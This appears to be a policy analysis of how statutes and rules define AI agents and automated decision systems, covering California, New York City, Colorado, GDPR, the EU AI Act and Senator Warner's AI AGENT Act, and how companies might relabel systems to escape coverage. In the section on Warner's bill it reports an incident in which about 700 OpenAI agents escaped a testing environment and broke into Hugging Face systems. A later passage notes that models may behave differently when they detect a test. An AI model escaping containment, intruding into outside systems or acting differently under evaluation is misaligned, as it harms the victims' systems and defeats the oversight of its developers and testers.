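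Requiring all three capabilities offered another way to avoid the definition. The insurer could run its agent entirely on its own network. The agent would read claims, decide them and write each payment into a queue, and an ordinary payments program would send the money to the bank. Because the agent would never leave the network, it would lack the third capability. The June text did count capabilities that an agent had "in conjunction with other agentic artificial intelligence", but the payments program isn't AI. A flight-booking agent couldn't avoid the definition this way, because it needs internet access to book flights. The requirement would therefore have covered agents that shop but excluded agents that work inside large organisations, including those that make decisions about employees and policyholders.

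CAIDP proposed its own definition, which required any one of three capabilities. But it covered only AI "with multiple coordinated AI agents", so it would have excluded a single agent, even one with every permission. CAIDP is very unlikely to have wanted this, since it had complained that the June text missed systems able to carry out tasks and reach external services. Deleting the phrase would make the definition too broad, because one of the capabilities includes "controlling or executing actions or tasks", which an AI spam filter does whenever it moves a message to the junk folder. The proposal also used the term "AI agents" without defining it.

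Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection sketched a simpler definition, which covers a system of one or more agents that can "autonomously or semi-autonomously" divide up a complex job, adjust as conditions change, and "select, direct, or execute actions" to carry it out. The committee argued that such a basic definition should start broad, before other statutes rely on it. Legislators can narrow it for a particular law by adding a term such as "covered AI system", which is generally easier than widening a narrow definition when new products appear. Including the word "semi-autonomously" also makes the definition hard to avoid by adding an approval button.

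Cabaldon worried that the legislature could over-regulate or under-regulate tools that vary widely in what they can do. A broad definition can also weaken the reason to redesign a system. If the vendor removes the claims software's permission to pay, so that it only suggests an amount to a clerk, the software may still "select" actions semi-autonomously. It would then stay in the same category as the version that pays unattended, and the vendor would get no relief for building the safer version. The committee could reply that later laws can each make this distinction. They can, but companies would then game the narrower terms. The committee's approach still has a practical advantage, because a loophole in one law's terms would not affect the other laws, as a loophole in the shared definition would.

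The July text dropped "stochastic" and made leaving the network one example among several. It covered a system that can pursue multistep goals by "independently" dividing or delegating them, adjust its behaviour "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent", and act in the world. A vendor could add an approval step and argue that its agent waits for consent. That argument should fail if customers can switch the step off, because the definition covers what a system "can" do. But the text doesn't specify whether to judge the product as shipped or as the customer has configured it.

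The July text also excluded any system that both "only responds to direct prompts and instructions" and has no access to a network or shell. Most agents start from a direct instruction, such as "clear today's claims", so a vendor could argue that its product meets the first condition. A court might limit that condition to systems that do one thing per instruction. If it accepted the vendor's reading, the exclusion would depend only on network and shell access, and the insurer's agent on its internal network would again be excluded.

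A small wording change made the exclusion easier to use. The June version applied to a system that "can respond only" to prompts and has no network or shell "capability". The July version applied to one that "only responds" and "lacks" network or shell access. The July wording depends more on a system's current settings, so a company could more easily satisfy it by blocking outgoing connections before an inspection and restoring them a week later.

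The list of examples in the July text ends mid-phrase, with "operating outside its own". Judging by the June text, the missing words are probably "network or shell", though "environment" would also fit. A court could probably ignore the phrase, because it is only one example of acting in the world, but a company could use it to dispute coverage.

The four versions classify two single agents quite differently:

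| Version | Claims agent on the insurer's own network | Flight-booking agent on the open web |
|---|---|---|
| June text | Outside, because it never leaves the network | Covered |
| CAIDP's proposal | Outside, because it is a single agent | Outside, because it is a single agent |
| Committee staff's sketch | Covered | Covered |
| July text | Open to dispute, because of the exclusion | Covered |

### Whether any enacted law defines AI agents

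The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved the amended bill 12–0. The Assembly's Appropriations Committee then held it on 13 August 2026, which usually ends a bill's chances for the session. The Senate had earlier voted 39–0 for a different version of SB 1106, which would have required data brokers (companies that trade in personal information) to check for people's deletion requests every 30 days instead of every 45.

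CAIDP wrote that SB 1106 would be the first federal or state law to define agentic AI. No American or EU statute appears to have done so since. E-SIGN defines "electronic agent," but its definition also covers ordinary automation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) described agentic AI as a topic only starting to emerge in state legislatures, where definitions remained uncertain.

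California has enacted a law under which words such as "person" and "member of the public" in the state's open-government laws do not include "artificial intelligence systems, autonomous agents, or robots" (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). The law defines artificial intelligence but not autonomous agents. The omission matters little here because the list includes AI systems of every kind, so a company gains nothing by claiming that its product isn't autonomous.

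SB 1159 still lets people use AI agents in their own dealings with government if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". If a firm's software filed ten thousand records requests in one customer's name, calling the software an assistant would not help the firm, because the limit depends on how many requests arrive, which the agency can count.

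### Senator Warner's bill and the value of being an agent

A definition can also create a reason to claim the label. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Under the bill, the user of a large online platform could appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, manage posts and change account settings "on the same terms as a user".

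The June draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the previous year. The owner of such a platform would have to maintain an interface for outside agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. Access on those terms would be very valuable to a start-up whose agent a platform now blocks.

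The draft has no test of autonomy. It defines a custodial user agent as a "software-based agent" that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a platform in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". The definition doesn't mention AI either, so a script that logs in every Monday and downloads invoices could qualify. The summary in *AI AGENT Act*, from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes AI agents as acting autonomously "or according to preestablished rules or objectives", and the script follows preestablished rules. The word "agent" may not narrow the definition much. W3C, which sets web standards, uses "user agent" in *Web User Agents* (2026) for any software that interacts with others on its user's behalf, including email clients and PDF viewers.

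The maker of a price-tracking script would therefore have a reason to present it as an agent but would not need to invent autonomy for it. Some companies would be more tempted to exaggerate their products' loyalty than their autonomy. Under the draft, an agent may not benefit itself to the user's detriment, and it may use personal data only to provide the service, never for advertising, profiling or sale. It must also act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records of its actions. A data broker that registered its software to get onto a platform would be barred from selling what it collected there. Tying the privilege to these duties should discourage false claims, as requiring one description for everyone did in the vendor's case, but only if somebody enforces the duties.

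That job would fall mainly to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. A provider would have to register with the FTC before its agent used a platform's interface. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes this as a registry for "trusted AI agents". Yet the draft lets the FTC accept self-attestation, in which providers vouch for themselves. The FTC or a recognised certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration, and the draft doesn't clearly require the evaluation to be finished before the agent gets access. A falsely described product might therefore be on the platforms for almost six months before anybody checked it. The penalties could then be severe, because the FTC could remove the provider from the registry and would count each affected user as a separate violation when it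 set the fine.

Certifiers would publish standards for agents and assess them periodically. Certification would create a rebuttable presumption that an agent met its duties, which gives providers a reason to look for a lenient certifier. To keep certifiers independent, the draft would disqualify any that gets most of its revenue from a single agent provider or platform. But a certifier could still get all its revenue from agent providers as a group and have to compete for their business.

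Platforms would do some of the policing. They see the traffic, so they could notice a data-collection tool posing as a shopping agent, and they could deny access to agents that failed reasonable security standards. They would also have a commercial reason to accuse honest rivals. To address this, the draft requires platforms to report each denial and allows the provider to appeal to the FTC.

The same draft bill could lead start-ups to over-label their products and platforms to under-label their own assistants. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) explains that a shopper who chose Alexa would be entitled to have it act in the shopper's interests and not Amazon's. To avoid this duty, a platform could describe its assistant as a shopping feature that no user had "expressly authorized". The draft also requires a platform to offer rivals an interface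 equivalent to the one it gives its own "custodial user service", but does not define that term.

Some providers might avoid the registry altogether. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill doesn't address an agent that controls the user's browser and deals with the platform as if it were the user. The provider of such an agent would give up guaranteed access but could try to avoid the duties by calling its product a browser.

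A definition designed to grant access is also a poor basis for controlling dangerous agents. When Warner introduced the bill, he cited an incident that month in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, about 700 agents carried out the attack. The draft would not have classed them as custodial user agents, because no user had expressly authorised them to deal with a platform. A definition based on the ability to run code and reach outside systems would have covered them.

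### Measuring autonomy

Legislators who want duties to increase with autonomy need a way to measure it. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed five levels based on the user's role. The user is an operator at the lowest level, then a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and finally an observer, who watches and can stop the agent. They treat the level as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable model can run at a low level. In the insurer's software, the clerk is an approver while the approval rule is on and at most an observer once it is off. But a vendor could present the "approve all" button as an approval step and claim the lower level of autonomy.

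Autonomy alone is a poor measure of how much an agent can affect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, therefore describe agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect the environment), the complexity of their goals, and generality. A research agent that reads for hours without supervision has a lot of autonomy but little efficacy. Insurance claims software may do only one job and occasionally stop for a clerk's input, but its errors can leave someone without money for a new roof. A legal threshold based on autonomy would impose duties on the research agent before the claims software. Using all four dimensions avoids that mistake, but it produces a profile rather than a single score, so a legislature would still have to decide which profiles to regulate.

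Nannini and colleagues advise providers to list an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. In their view, an agent's regulatory profile depends on the domain it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect, and much less on its internal architecture. An inspector can check such a list against the running system more easily than they can check a claim that the product operates at level three.

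Usage data show that the same software can be more autonomous with some users than with others, so its design alone doesn't determine how autonomous it is. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before stopping, how often users let it act without approving each step, and how often they interrupted it. Experienced users approved everything automatically about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted more. A regulator who counted only approvals would miss the users who had stopped approving each step but were still watching. Anthropic can see much of this in its own product, but when another company builds an agent on its model, Anthropic sees the requests to the model and not the whole system around them.

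Outsiders see less. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey by academic researchers, documented thirty agents, largely from public information, and found that developers disclosed much less about safety than about capabilities. A survey of this kind depends heavily on vendors' descriptions of their own products. A regulator with the power to inspect could use better evidence:

- Permissions show which accounts, databases and payment systems an agent can reach.
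- The number of actions per approval shows how much each human decision covers.
- Logs show what the agent did and which settings were in force at the time.

The insurer's "approve all" button releases 400 payments with one approval, whereas a clerk who decides each claim separately releases one payment per approval. The vendor could try to hide this difference by programming the 400 payments as a single "batch" action, so the regulator should count payments, or people affected, however the software groups them. The insurer could also have its clerk click 400 times. If the clerk finished in ten minutes, the regulator could see from the logs that each claim took an average of 1.5 seconds, too little time to read it.

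Goodman doubts that agents can yet produce the records the AI AGENT Act would require. Reliable explanations of an agent's actions are not available, and when several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to any of them. This is a serious problem for enforcing a duty of loyalty, because the reason for a purchase may matter as much as the purchase. It matters less for deciding whether a system is an agent, because a regulator mostly needs to know what the software did and whether a person approved it. The bank's payment records do not depend on the agent's explanation.

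Testing what a system could do is less reliable than checking what it has permission to do, because models may behave differently when they detect a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. But an administrator can change permissions in seconds, as the insurer's did, so an inspector would need to see past settings as well as the current ones.

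## Definitions based on the system's part in a decision

An inspector can know a system's permissions without knowing how much a particular decision depended on it. Many laws therefore base their definitions on whether the software made the decision, mostly made it or only influenced it. From narrowest to broadest, the four common wordings cover cases where an organisation relies "solely" on a system, the system "substantially replaces" human decision-making, the organisation "primarily relies" on the system, or the system's output "materially influences" the outcome.

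Suppose the insurer also buys software that scores its claims clerks every month and recommends dismissing the lowest scorers. It could use the software in at least four ways:

- Automatic: the software sends the dismissal letter.
- Click-through: a manager clicks "confirm" on each recommendation without opening the clerk's file.
- Checked: a manager opens the file, looks for obvious mistakes, and follows the recommendation nearly every time.
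- Full review: a manager reads the file and the score, interviews the clerk's supervisor, and then decides.

On their ordinary meanings, the four wordings would treat these arrangements roughly as follows.

| Wording | Automatic | Click-through | Checked | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Solely" | Covered | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| "Substantially replaces" | Covered | Covered | Probably outside | Outside |
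| "Primarily relies" | Covered | Covered | Probably covered | Probably outside |
| "Materially influences" | Covered | Covered | Covered | Open to dispute |

A company can avoid the narrowest definition by paying someone to confirm each decision with a click. It can avoid the broadest only by keeping the score from its managers or showing that the score hardly affected the decision. Whether the two intermediate definitions apply depends on what a manager does after seeing a recommendation and before confirming it, which may leave little evidence.

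### "Solely" in European law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

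In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, under which the article would stop applying once a manager clicked "confirm". Under the guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach to drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their part in the decisions to be little more than symbolic.

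The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a different way around Article 22 in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to banks. A woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, but it would not give her the details. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and the bank made the decision. The bank had staff who could formally decide, so neither company appeared to be making a solely automated decision.

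The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also noted that, under SCHUFA's reading, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to borrowers because it had made no decision. The bank could not explain it either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

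The ruling makes it harder to escape the law by dividing a decision between two companies. But "draws strongly" is a matter of degree, which the test had not seemed to involve, and national courts have to judge it case by case. A bank could start considering income and employment too, then argue that it no longer draws strongly on the score. This would be redesign if the bank really weighed those facts, but label gaming if it still refused almost all applicants with low scores. The refusal rate for those applicants would be good evidence of gaming.

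How the ruling applies to a bank that calculates its own scores is less clear. The court's reasoning about the effect of a score would apply equally, but its concern that nobody could explain the score would matter less, because the bank would both calculate the score and make the final decision.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretion in hiring and promotion. The city's consumer protection agency defined that phrase narrowly, so the law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, publish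 a summary of the results and notify candidates.

An employer can game the comparison of weights by changing how it lists its criteria. Suppose it ranks applicants by a total in which an AI score counts for 40%, an interview for 30% and a CV rating for 30%. The AI score has the largest weight, so the law applies. If the employer merges the interview and the CV rating into a "recruiter's assessment" worth 60%, the AI score no longer has the largest weight, even though every applicant's total stays the same.

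A criterion can also decide the ranking despite having the smaller formal weight. Suppose the AI score has a weight of 0.4 and the recruiter's assessment has a weight of 0.6. The AI scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of 20 points, while recruiters give almost everyone about 70, with a standard deviation of 2. The AI score then contributes 0.4 × 20 = 8 points of spread to the totals, and the recruiter's assessment contributes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If the two vary independently, the AI score accounts for about 98% of the variance in the totals.

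In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers were following the law. They had 155 student investigators search for the required documents as a job applicant would. Of the 391 employers they checked, only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates.

These figures cannot show how many of the other 373 employers broke the law by failing to publish an audit. Some may have used no automated tool. Others may have used one and concluded, rightly or wrongly, that it fell outside the definition. The rest may have used a tool they knew the law covered and ignored their duties. An outsider cannot tell these groups apart, because an employer that decides the law does not apply has nothing to publish or file. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". To separate the groups, an investigator would need internal records of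 which tools each employer used and how much weight it gave them.

The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group, so if a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The tools may have been fair by this measure, but an employer that received a bad result could also have decided that the law did not cover its tool and published nothing.

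The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city agency had surveyed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. The agency had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools, and operators at the city's helpline misrouted three-quarters of the auditors' test calls.

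The audit is better evidence about the agency than about employers. Two thorough reviews of the same 32 companies should not differ so widely. But the 17 instances were only potential violations, and an employer could still argue that its tool did not outweigh the other criteria. An agency that waits for complaints will also miss most violations of this kind, because an applicant who never received a notice may not know that the employer used a tool.

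### California's privacy rules

California's privacy agency narrowed its definition of automated decision-making technology while writing its rules. Its formal draft of November 2024 covered technology that replaced human decision-making or "substantially facilitated" it, for example by producing a score that a person used as a key factor. In May 2025, after heavy criticism from businesses, the agency dropped "substantially facilitated" from the definition. The final rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and businesses must comply with them from 1 January 2027.

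The change matters most when a person checks the software's output. Under the 2024 draft, the insurer's scoring software would have been ADMT even though a manager opened each file, because the score was a key factor in every dismissal. Under the final rules, the software falls outside the definition if the manager is involved enough in the decision, no matter how often the manager follows its recommendation.

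*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) sets out a three-part test for whether a human is involved enough in a decision. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, examine it alongside any other relevant information, and have the power to reach a different decision. A manager who clicks "confirm" without opening the file fails the second part, as does a clerk who presses "approve all" on four hundred claims.

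This test improves on the bare word "solely" because an employer has to do something useful to escape it. It must train reviewers, give them the file and let them disagree, and most of that would count as redesign. But the three conditions cover only how a review should work, not whether it ever changes anything. A manager could satisfy all three and still agree with the software every time, perhaps because the software is usually right or because disagreeing means writing a long explanation. The employer also judges whether its own reviewers qualify. If it decides they do, it owes its workers no notice under these rules, and the workers have little chance to dispute that decision.

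### "Primarily relies": California's SB 947

California's SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, combines two of the wordings. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must have a person corroborate the decision. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) defines such a system by its output and its use in decisions. The definition is not limited to tools marketed as AI, as CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) notes, so renaming the software would not take it outside the definition.

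The corroboration duty rules out the simplest click-through arrangement, in which a manager approves the system's output without checking it. The manager must corroborate the output using the data behind it or other relevant information, such as personnel files, peer reviews or witness interviews. If the manager cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on a system and that a person reviewed the decision.

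However, the word "or" gives employers an easy option. Suppose the scoring software ranks clerks by the number of claims they finish per hour. A manager could open the spreadsheet that the software used, confirm that a clerk's number is low, and record the decision as corroborated. This would catch a typing error in the data, but it would not reveal that the clerk handles the most complicated claims unless the manager also looked at the work itself. A manager who knew about the harder claims would have to treat the score as misleading, but the law does not clearly require the manager to find out.

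An employer might also deny that its reliance was primary, since the law does not define "primarily". SB 947 partly addresses this through its burden of proof. Once someone shows that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary or "deactivation" decision, the employer must show either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied with the corroboration and notice duties. This puts the burden on the side that has the logs and the manager's notes. A company that kept no record of its review would have difficulty meeting it.

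Someone still has to establish that the employer used a system, and the worker may not know that it did. The employer must send written notice only when it primarily relied on the software, so an employer that decides it did not will send none. Wright and colleagues found the same problem in New York. The Labor Commissioner can investigate, but needs a reason to start.

The clause on the burden of proof begins by referring to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the duties apply to a "disciplinary or termination decision". The law doesn't define deactivation, which usually means removing a gig worker's account. An employer might therefore argue that the burden never shifts when it dismisses an ordinary employee. A court would probably reject this argument because the same sentence ends by referring to a "termination decision", but it could delay a case.

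The civil penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose the insurer dismisses 50 clerks in a year and a proper review of each dismissal costs $120 of a manager's time, for a total of $6,000. If the insurer skipped every review and the state treated each dismissal as one violation, the penalties would total $25,000. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty would be $1,250, so skipping the reviews would be cheaper. The state can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which could deter an employer much more than the penalty. A collective bargaining agreement can waive the law, provided that it does so explicitly and protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way.

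### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed a broad test but replaced it before it took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) treated an AI system as high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one. The bill defined that term broadly, as a factor that assisted in the decision, was capable of altering the outcome and came from an AI system. An AI-generated score that a manager consulted and could have acted on would have met that definition even if it did not change the decision.

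In May 2026 the governor signed SB 26-189, which replaced those provisions, as the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines automated decision-making technology as technology that processes personal data to produce outputs used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person. Its main duties apply only when the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or insurance.

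An output has material influence if it is both a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision (one not too small to matter) and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, notes that this definition doesn't address the role of a human reviewer, whereas California's depends on it. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) objected that Colorado's threshold was significantly lower than California's. It asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law where a person keeps full authority over the decision. Under that presumption, a job description giving managers full authority might be enough to protect the click-through arrangement.

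Vendors could also relabel tools to fit some of the statute's exclusions. The Colorado General Assembly excluded any tool that a person uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. The insurer's vendor could remove the score and have the software write three lines about each clerk. If the summary of a low scorer opened with "frequent delays and two complaints", the manager would get much the same message. The vendor might also claim that a list with the weakest clerks at the top merely organizes information, although the statute names ranking as one way to affect an outcome. The word "solely" should help a court reject that claim, because a tool that orders people by predicted performance does more than organize information. A slanted summary would be harder to deal with. Another exclusion, for chatbots, depends partly on an acceptable-use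 policy, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*.

### Two meanings of "de minimis"

The legislature left the details of material influence to the state's Attorney General. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law offered two definitions of a de minimis factor in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) and asked the public to choose between them.

Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental", so an output can count even if other evidence mattered much more. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* says Standard 1 would probably cover a recommendation that "even just nudges" a decision. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is "not a substantial factor", and an output may be de minimis if independent evidence played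 a "significantly larger role".

The choice of standard affects whether the insurer must comply under the full-review arrangement. Suppose the manager is leaning towards dismissal after reading the clerk's file and hearing from the supervisor, and a low score removes any remaining doubt. Under Standard 1, the insurer would have to comply because the score probably had more than a trivial impact. Under Standard 2, it could argue that the file and the interview played a much larger role than the score. The checked arrangement would probably fall under both standards, because a search for obvious mistakes is hardly an independent analysis.

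Standard 1 is closer to what "de minimis" usually means, since a factor can be far smaller than the others without being trivial. But Standard 2 is also defensible. According to Zweifel-Keegan, "incidental, trivial or clerical" uses already fall outside material influence, and the Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026) had included the same exception in its framework for the law. If "de minimis" meant only "trivial", it would add little to that exception.

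Standard 2 is much easier to game, because it depends on how the output compares with everything else in the file. An employer could ask supervisors who had already seen the scores for written evaluations, then present those evaluations as independent evidence. A vendor could split one overall score into five, for speed, accuracy, attendance, attitude and customer ratings. For each score, the employer could then say that the other four played a larger role. A regulator could respond by treating related outputs as one and by checking whether the other evidence came first, but Standard 2 as proposed mentioned neither step.

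The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* argued that Standard 1 risked covering virtually any output that a decision-maker reviewed and happened to agree with. On 6 October the Department issued an interim draft that adopted Standard 2. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed the choice on the Chamber's behalf but objected to a presumption that remained in the draft.

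### The presumption of influence

Both August versions contained the same rebuttable presumption. The Department would presume that an output materially influenced a decision if the output was about the person concerned, the decision-maker reviewed it before or during the process, and it was consistent with the outcome. The presumption also applied when an employer used the output to screen what the decision-maker saw. For example, if a company used software to show its manager only the top 20 of 500 applicants, the Department would presume that the software's output materially influenced the rejection of the other 480.

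To rebut the presumption under Standard 1, an employer might show that the manager had recorded a judgment before seeing the score. Under Standard 2, it could show that a manager with enough knowledge and authority had analysed substantial other information, and that this information supported the outcome.

Crenshaw argues that the matching condition confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer and a good tool will often reach the same conclusion independently, so the presumption "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". Companies also have less reason to conduct a real review if they get no credit for it. The statute requires that the output affect the outcome, and agreement between the reviewer and the tool is not enough to show that it did.

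An experiment could show how often the score changes managers' decisions. Suppose the insurer hid the score from managers in a random half of cases, and they agreed with the software 80% of the time in those cases and 95% of the time in the rest. Seeing the score would then have changed at least 15 decisions in every 100. But if it only ever moved managers towards the software, about five in six of the matching decisions would have been the same without it, so a match in any single dismissal is weak evidence that the score influenced the decision.

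But a presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and the insurer can run this experiment while the dismissed clerk cannot. More simply, the insurer could have managers write down their view before they open the score. The complaint about incentives also seems overstated, since a documented independent review rebuts the presumption. The Chamber has a stronger case if small employers that review carefully but keep poor records end up with duties meant for others.

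Crenshaw also asked the Department to confirm that tools applying fixed human criteria, such as "threshold-based eligibility checks", are not covered. This is reasonable for a minimum grade that an employer chose in advance. But a vendor could apply a similar rule to a learned score, rejecting everyone below 60. The cut-off would be a fixed human criterion even though a model produced the score that decided each case. The August text was better because it let employers rely on "other" documented factors, such as a grade cut-off, that decided the case independently of the output.

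In July, before the Department had published a draft, the privacy advocacy group EPIC (2026), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked it to close "some of the loopholes in the legislative text". They urged stronger rules again in comments filed in October, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing on 26 October.

They might have raised a different problem with the matching condition, which is that an output can influence a decision without matching it. Suppose the software recommends dismissal and the manager gives a final warning instead. Without the recommendation, the clerk might have received no penalty, yet the August presumption would not apply because the outcomes differ. An employer could exploit this by setting its software to recommend a penalty one step harsher than the employer wanted. Its managers would then "overrule" the software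 every time and appear to be exercising independent judgment.

### The adopted rules and xAI's lawsuit

The Attorney General adopted the rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes a presumption that applies when an output ranks, scores, classifies or makes a recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". The adopted rules appear to omit the matching condition, which the Chamber had asked to have replaced with a narrower test. Without the condition, the presumption covers more decisions, including a warning given after the software recommends dismissal. An employer can still cite a decision that departed from the output as evidence that the output did not influence it, so the employer could still benefit from setting the software to recommend harsher action than it intends to take.

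The Department seems to have kept Standard 2. The adopted list of rebuttal evidence follows it closely and includes an independent analysis of substantial other information by someone with the authority and expertise to conduct it. The list also includes whether the reviewer "had the time reasonably necessary", which neither August version mentioned. This addition makes the click-through arrangement much harder to defend, because the insurer's logs would show how quickly a manager confirmed each dismissal.

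A hiring example in the rules shows how the presumption should work. A manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the rebuttal fails.

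A company that cannot rebut the presumption owes a rejected person an explanation within 30 days. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, would have required this explanation to describe the roles of both the software and any human reviewers. The person could then have compared it with whatever the company later told the Attorney General. The person can also ask for a human review, and under the adopted rules AI "may not assist" in that review. But a company that considers its software a de minimis factor will send no explanation, so here too the people best placed to complain may never learn that they could.

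The Department also had to consider divided decisions like the one in the SCHUFA case. In its August notice, it asked who should be responsible when a staffing agency runs the software and an employer relies on the output. The draft rules defined "deploy" as using covered ADMT in a way that materially influences a decision. An employer that acts on an agency's ranking arguably meets that definition, even if it doesn't run the software itself.

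As of 3 December, the rules had been adopted but were not yet final, according to Staney, and a lawsuit was delaying enforcement. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the 2024 law in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The case continued after that law was replaced. A court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules, so companies could have duties from 1 January that the state cannot yet enforce.

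Even after that, only the Attorney General will be able to enforce the law, and companies will have 60 days to correct a violation. In the earlier model, relabeling costs the vendor $20,000 and redesigning costs $250,000. If a company that is caught can avoid a fine by redesigning its system within the 60 days, relabeling at a 5% detection rate has an expected cost of $20,000 + 0.05 × $250,000 = $32,500. Relabeling would remain cheaper than redesigning at once as long as the state caught fewer than 92% of the companies that did it. The result would change if the Attorney General could show that a company had knowingly mislabeled its system and deny it the chance to correct the violation without penalty.

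## Definitions based on declared purpose

The EU AI Act classifies most high-risk systems by their intended purpose, which the provider declares before the first sale. It does so because the provider needs to know its duties while it is still testing and documenting the software, before anyone can tell how closely an employer's managers will review the scores it produces. This approach gives the provider an early answer, but also considerable control over how its system is classified.

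The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. A vendor that called its product an "autonomous agent" on its sales page and "decision support" in its compliance file would therefore supply evidence against itself.

### How the EU AI Act classifies a system

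Article 6 of the AI Act, shown as amended in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provides two routes to high-risk status. The first covers AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. It applies if the AI is a safety component or the product itself, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, which spans eight areas. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include sorting CVs, scoring exams and scoring borrowers.

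Annex III lists the evaluation of workers, so it covers the insurer's software that scores claims clerks and recommends dismissals. It does not cover the software that pays or refuses claims for storm damage, even with the approval rule switched off, because the insurance entry includes only risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The Commission must consider autonomy, among other factors, before it adds a use to the list, but an agent does not become high-risk merely by acting alone.

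A listed system can still escape under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. The exemption applies if the provider intends the system to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of something a person has already done
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
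- prepare for an assessment relevant to one of the listed uses

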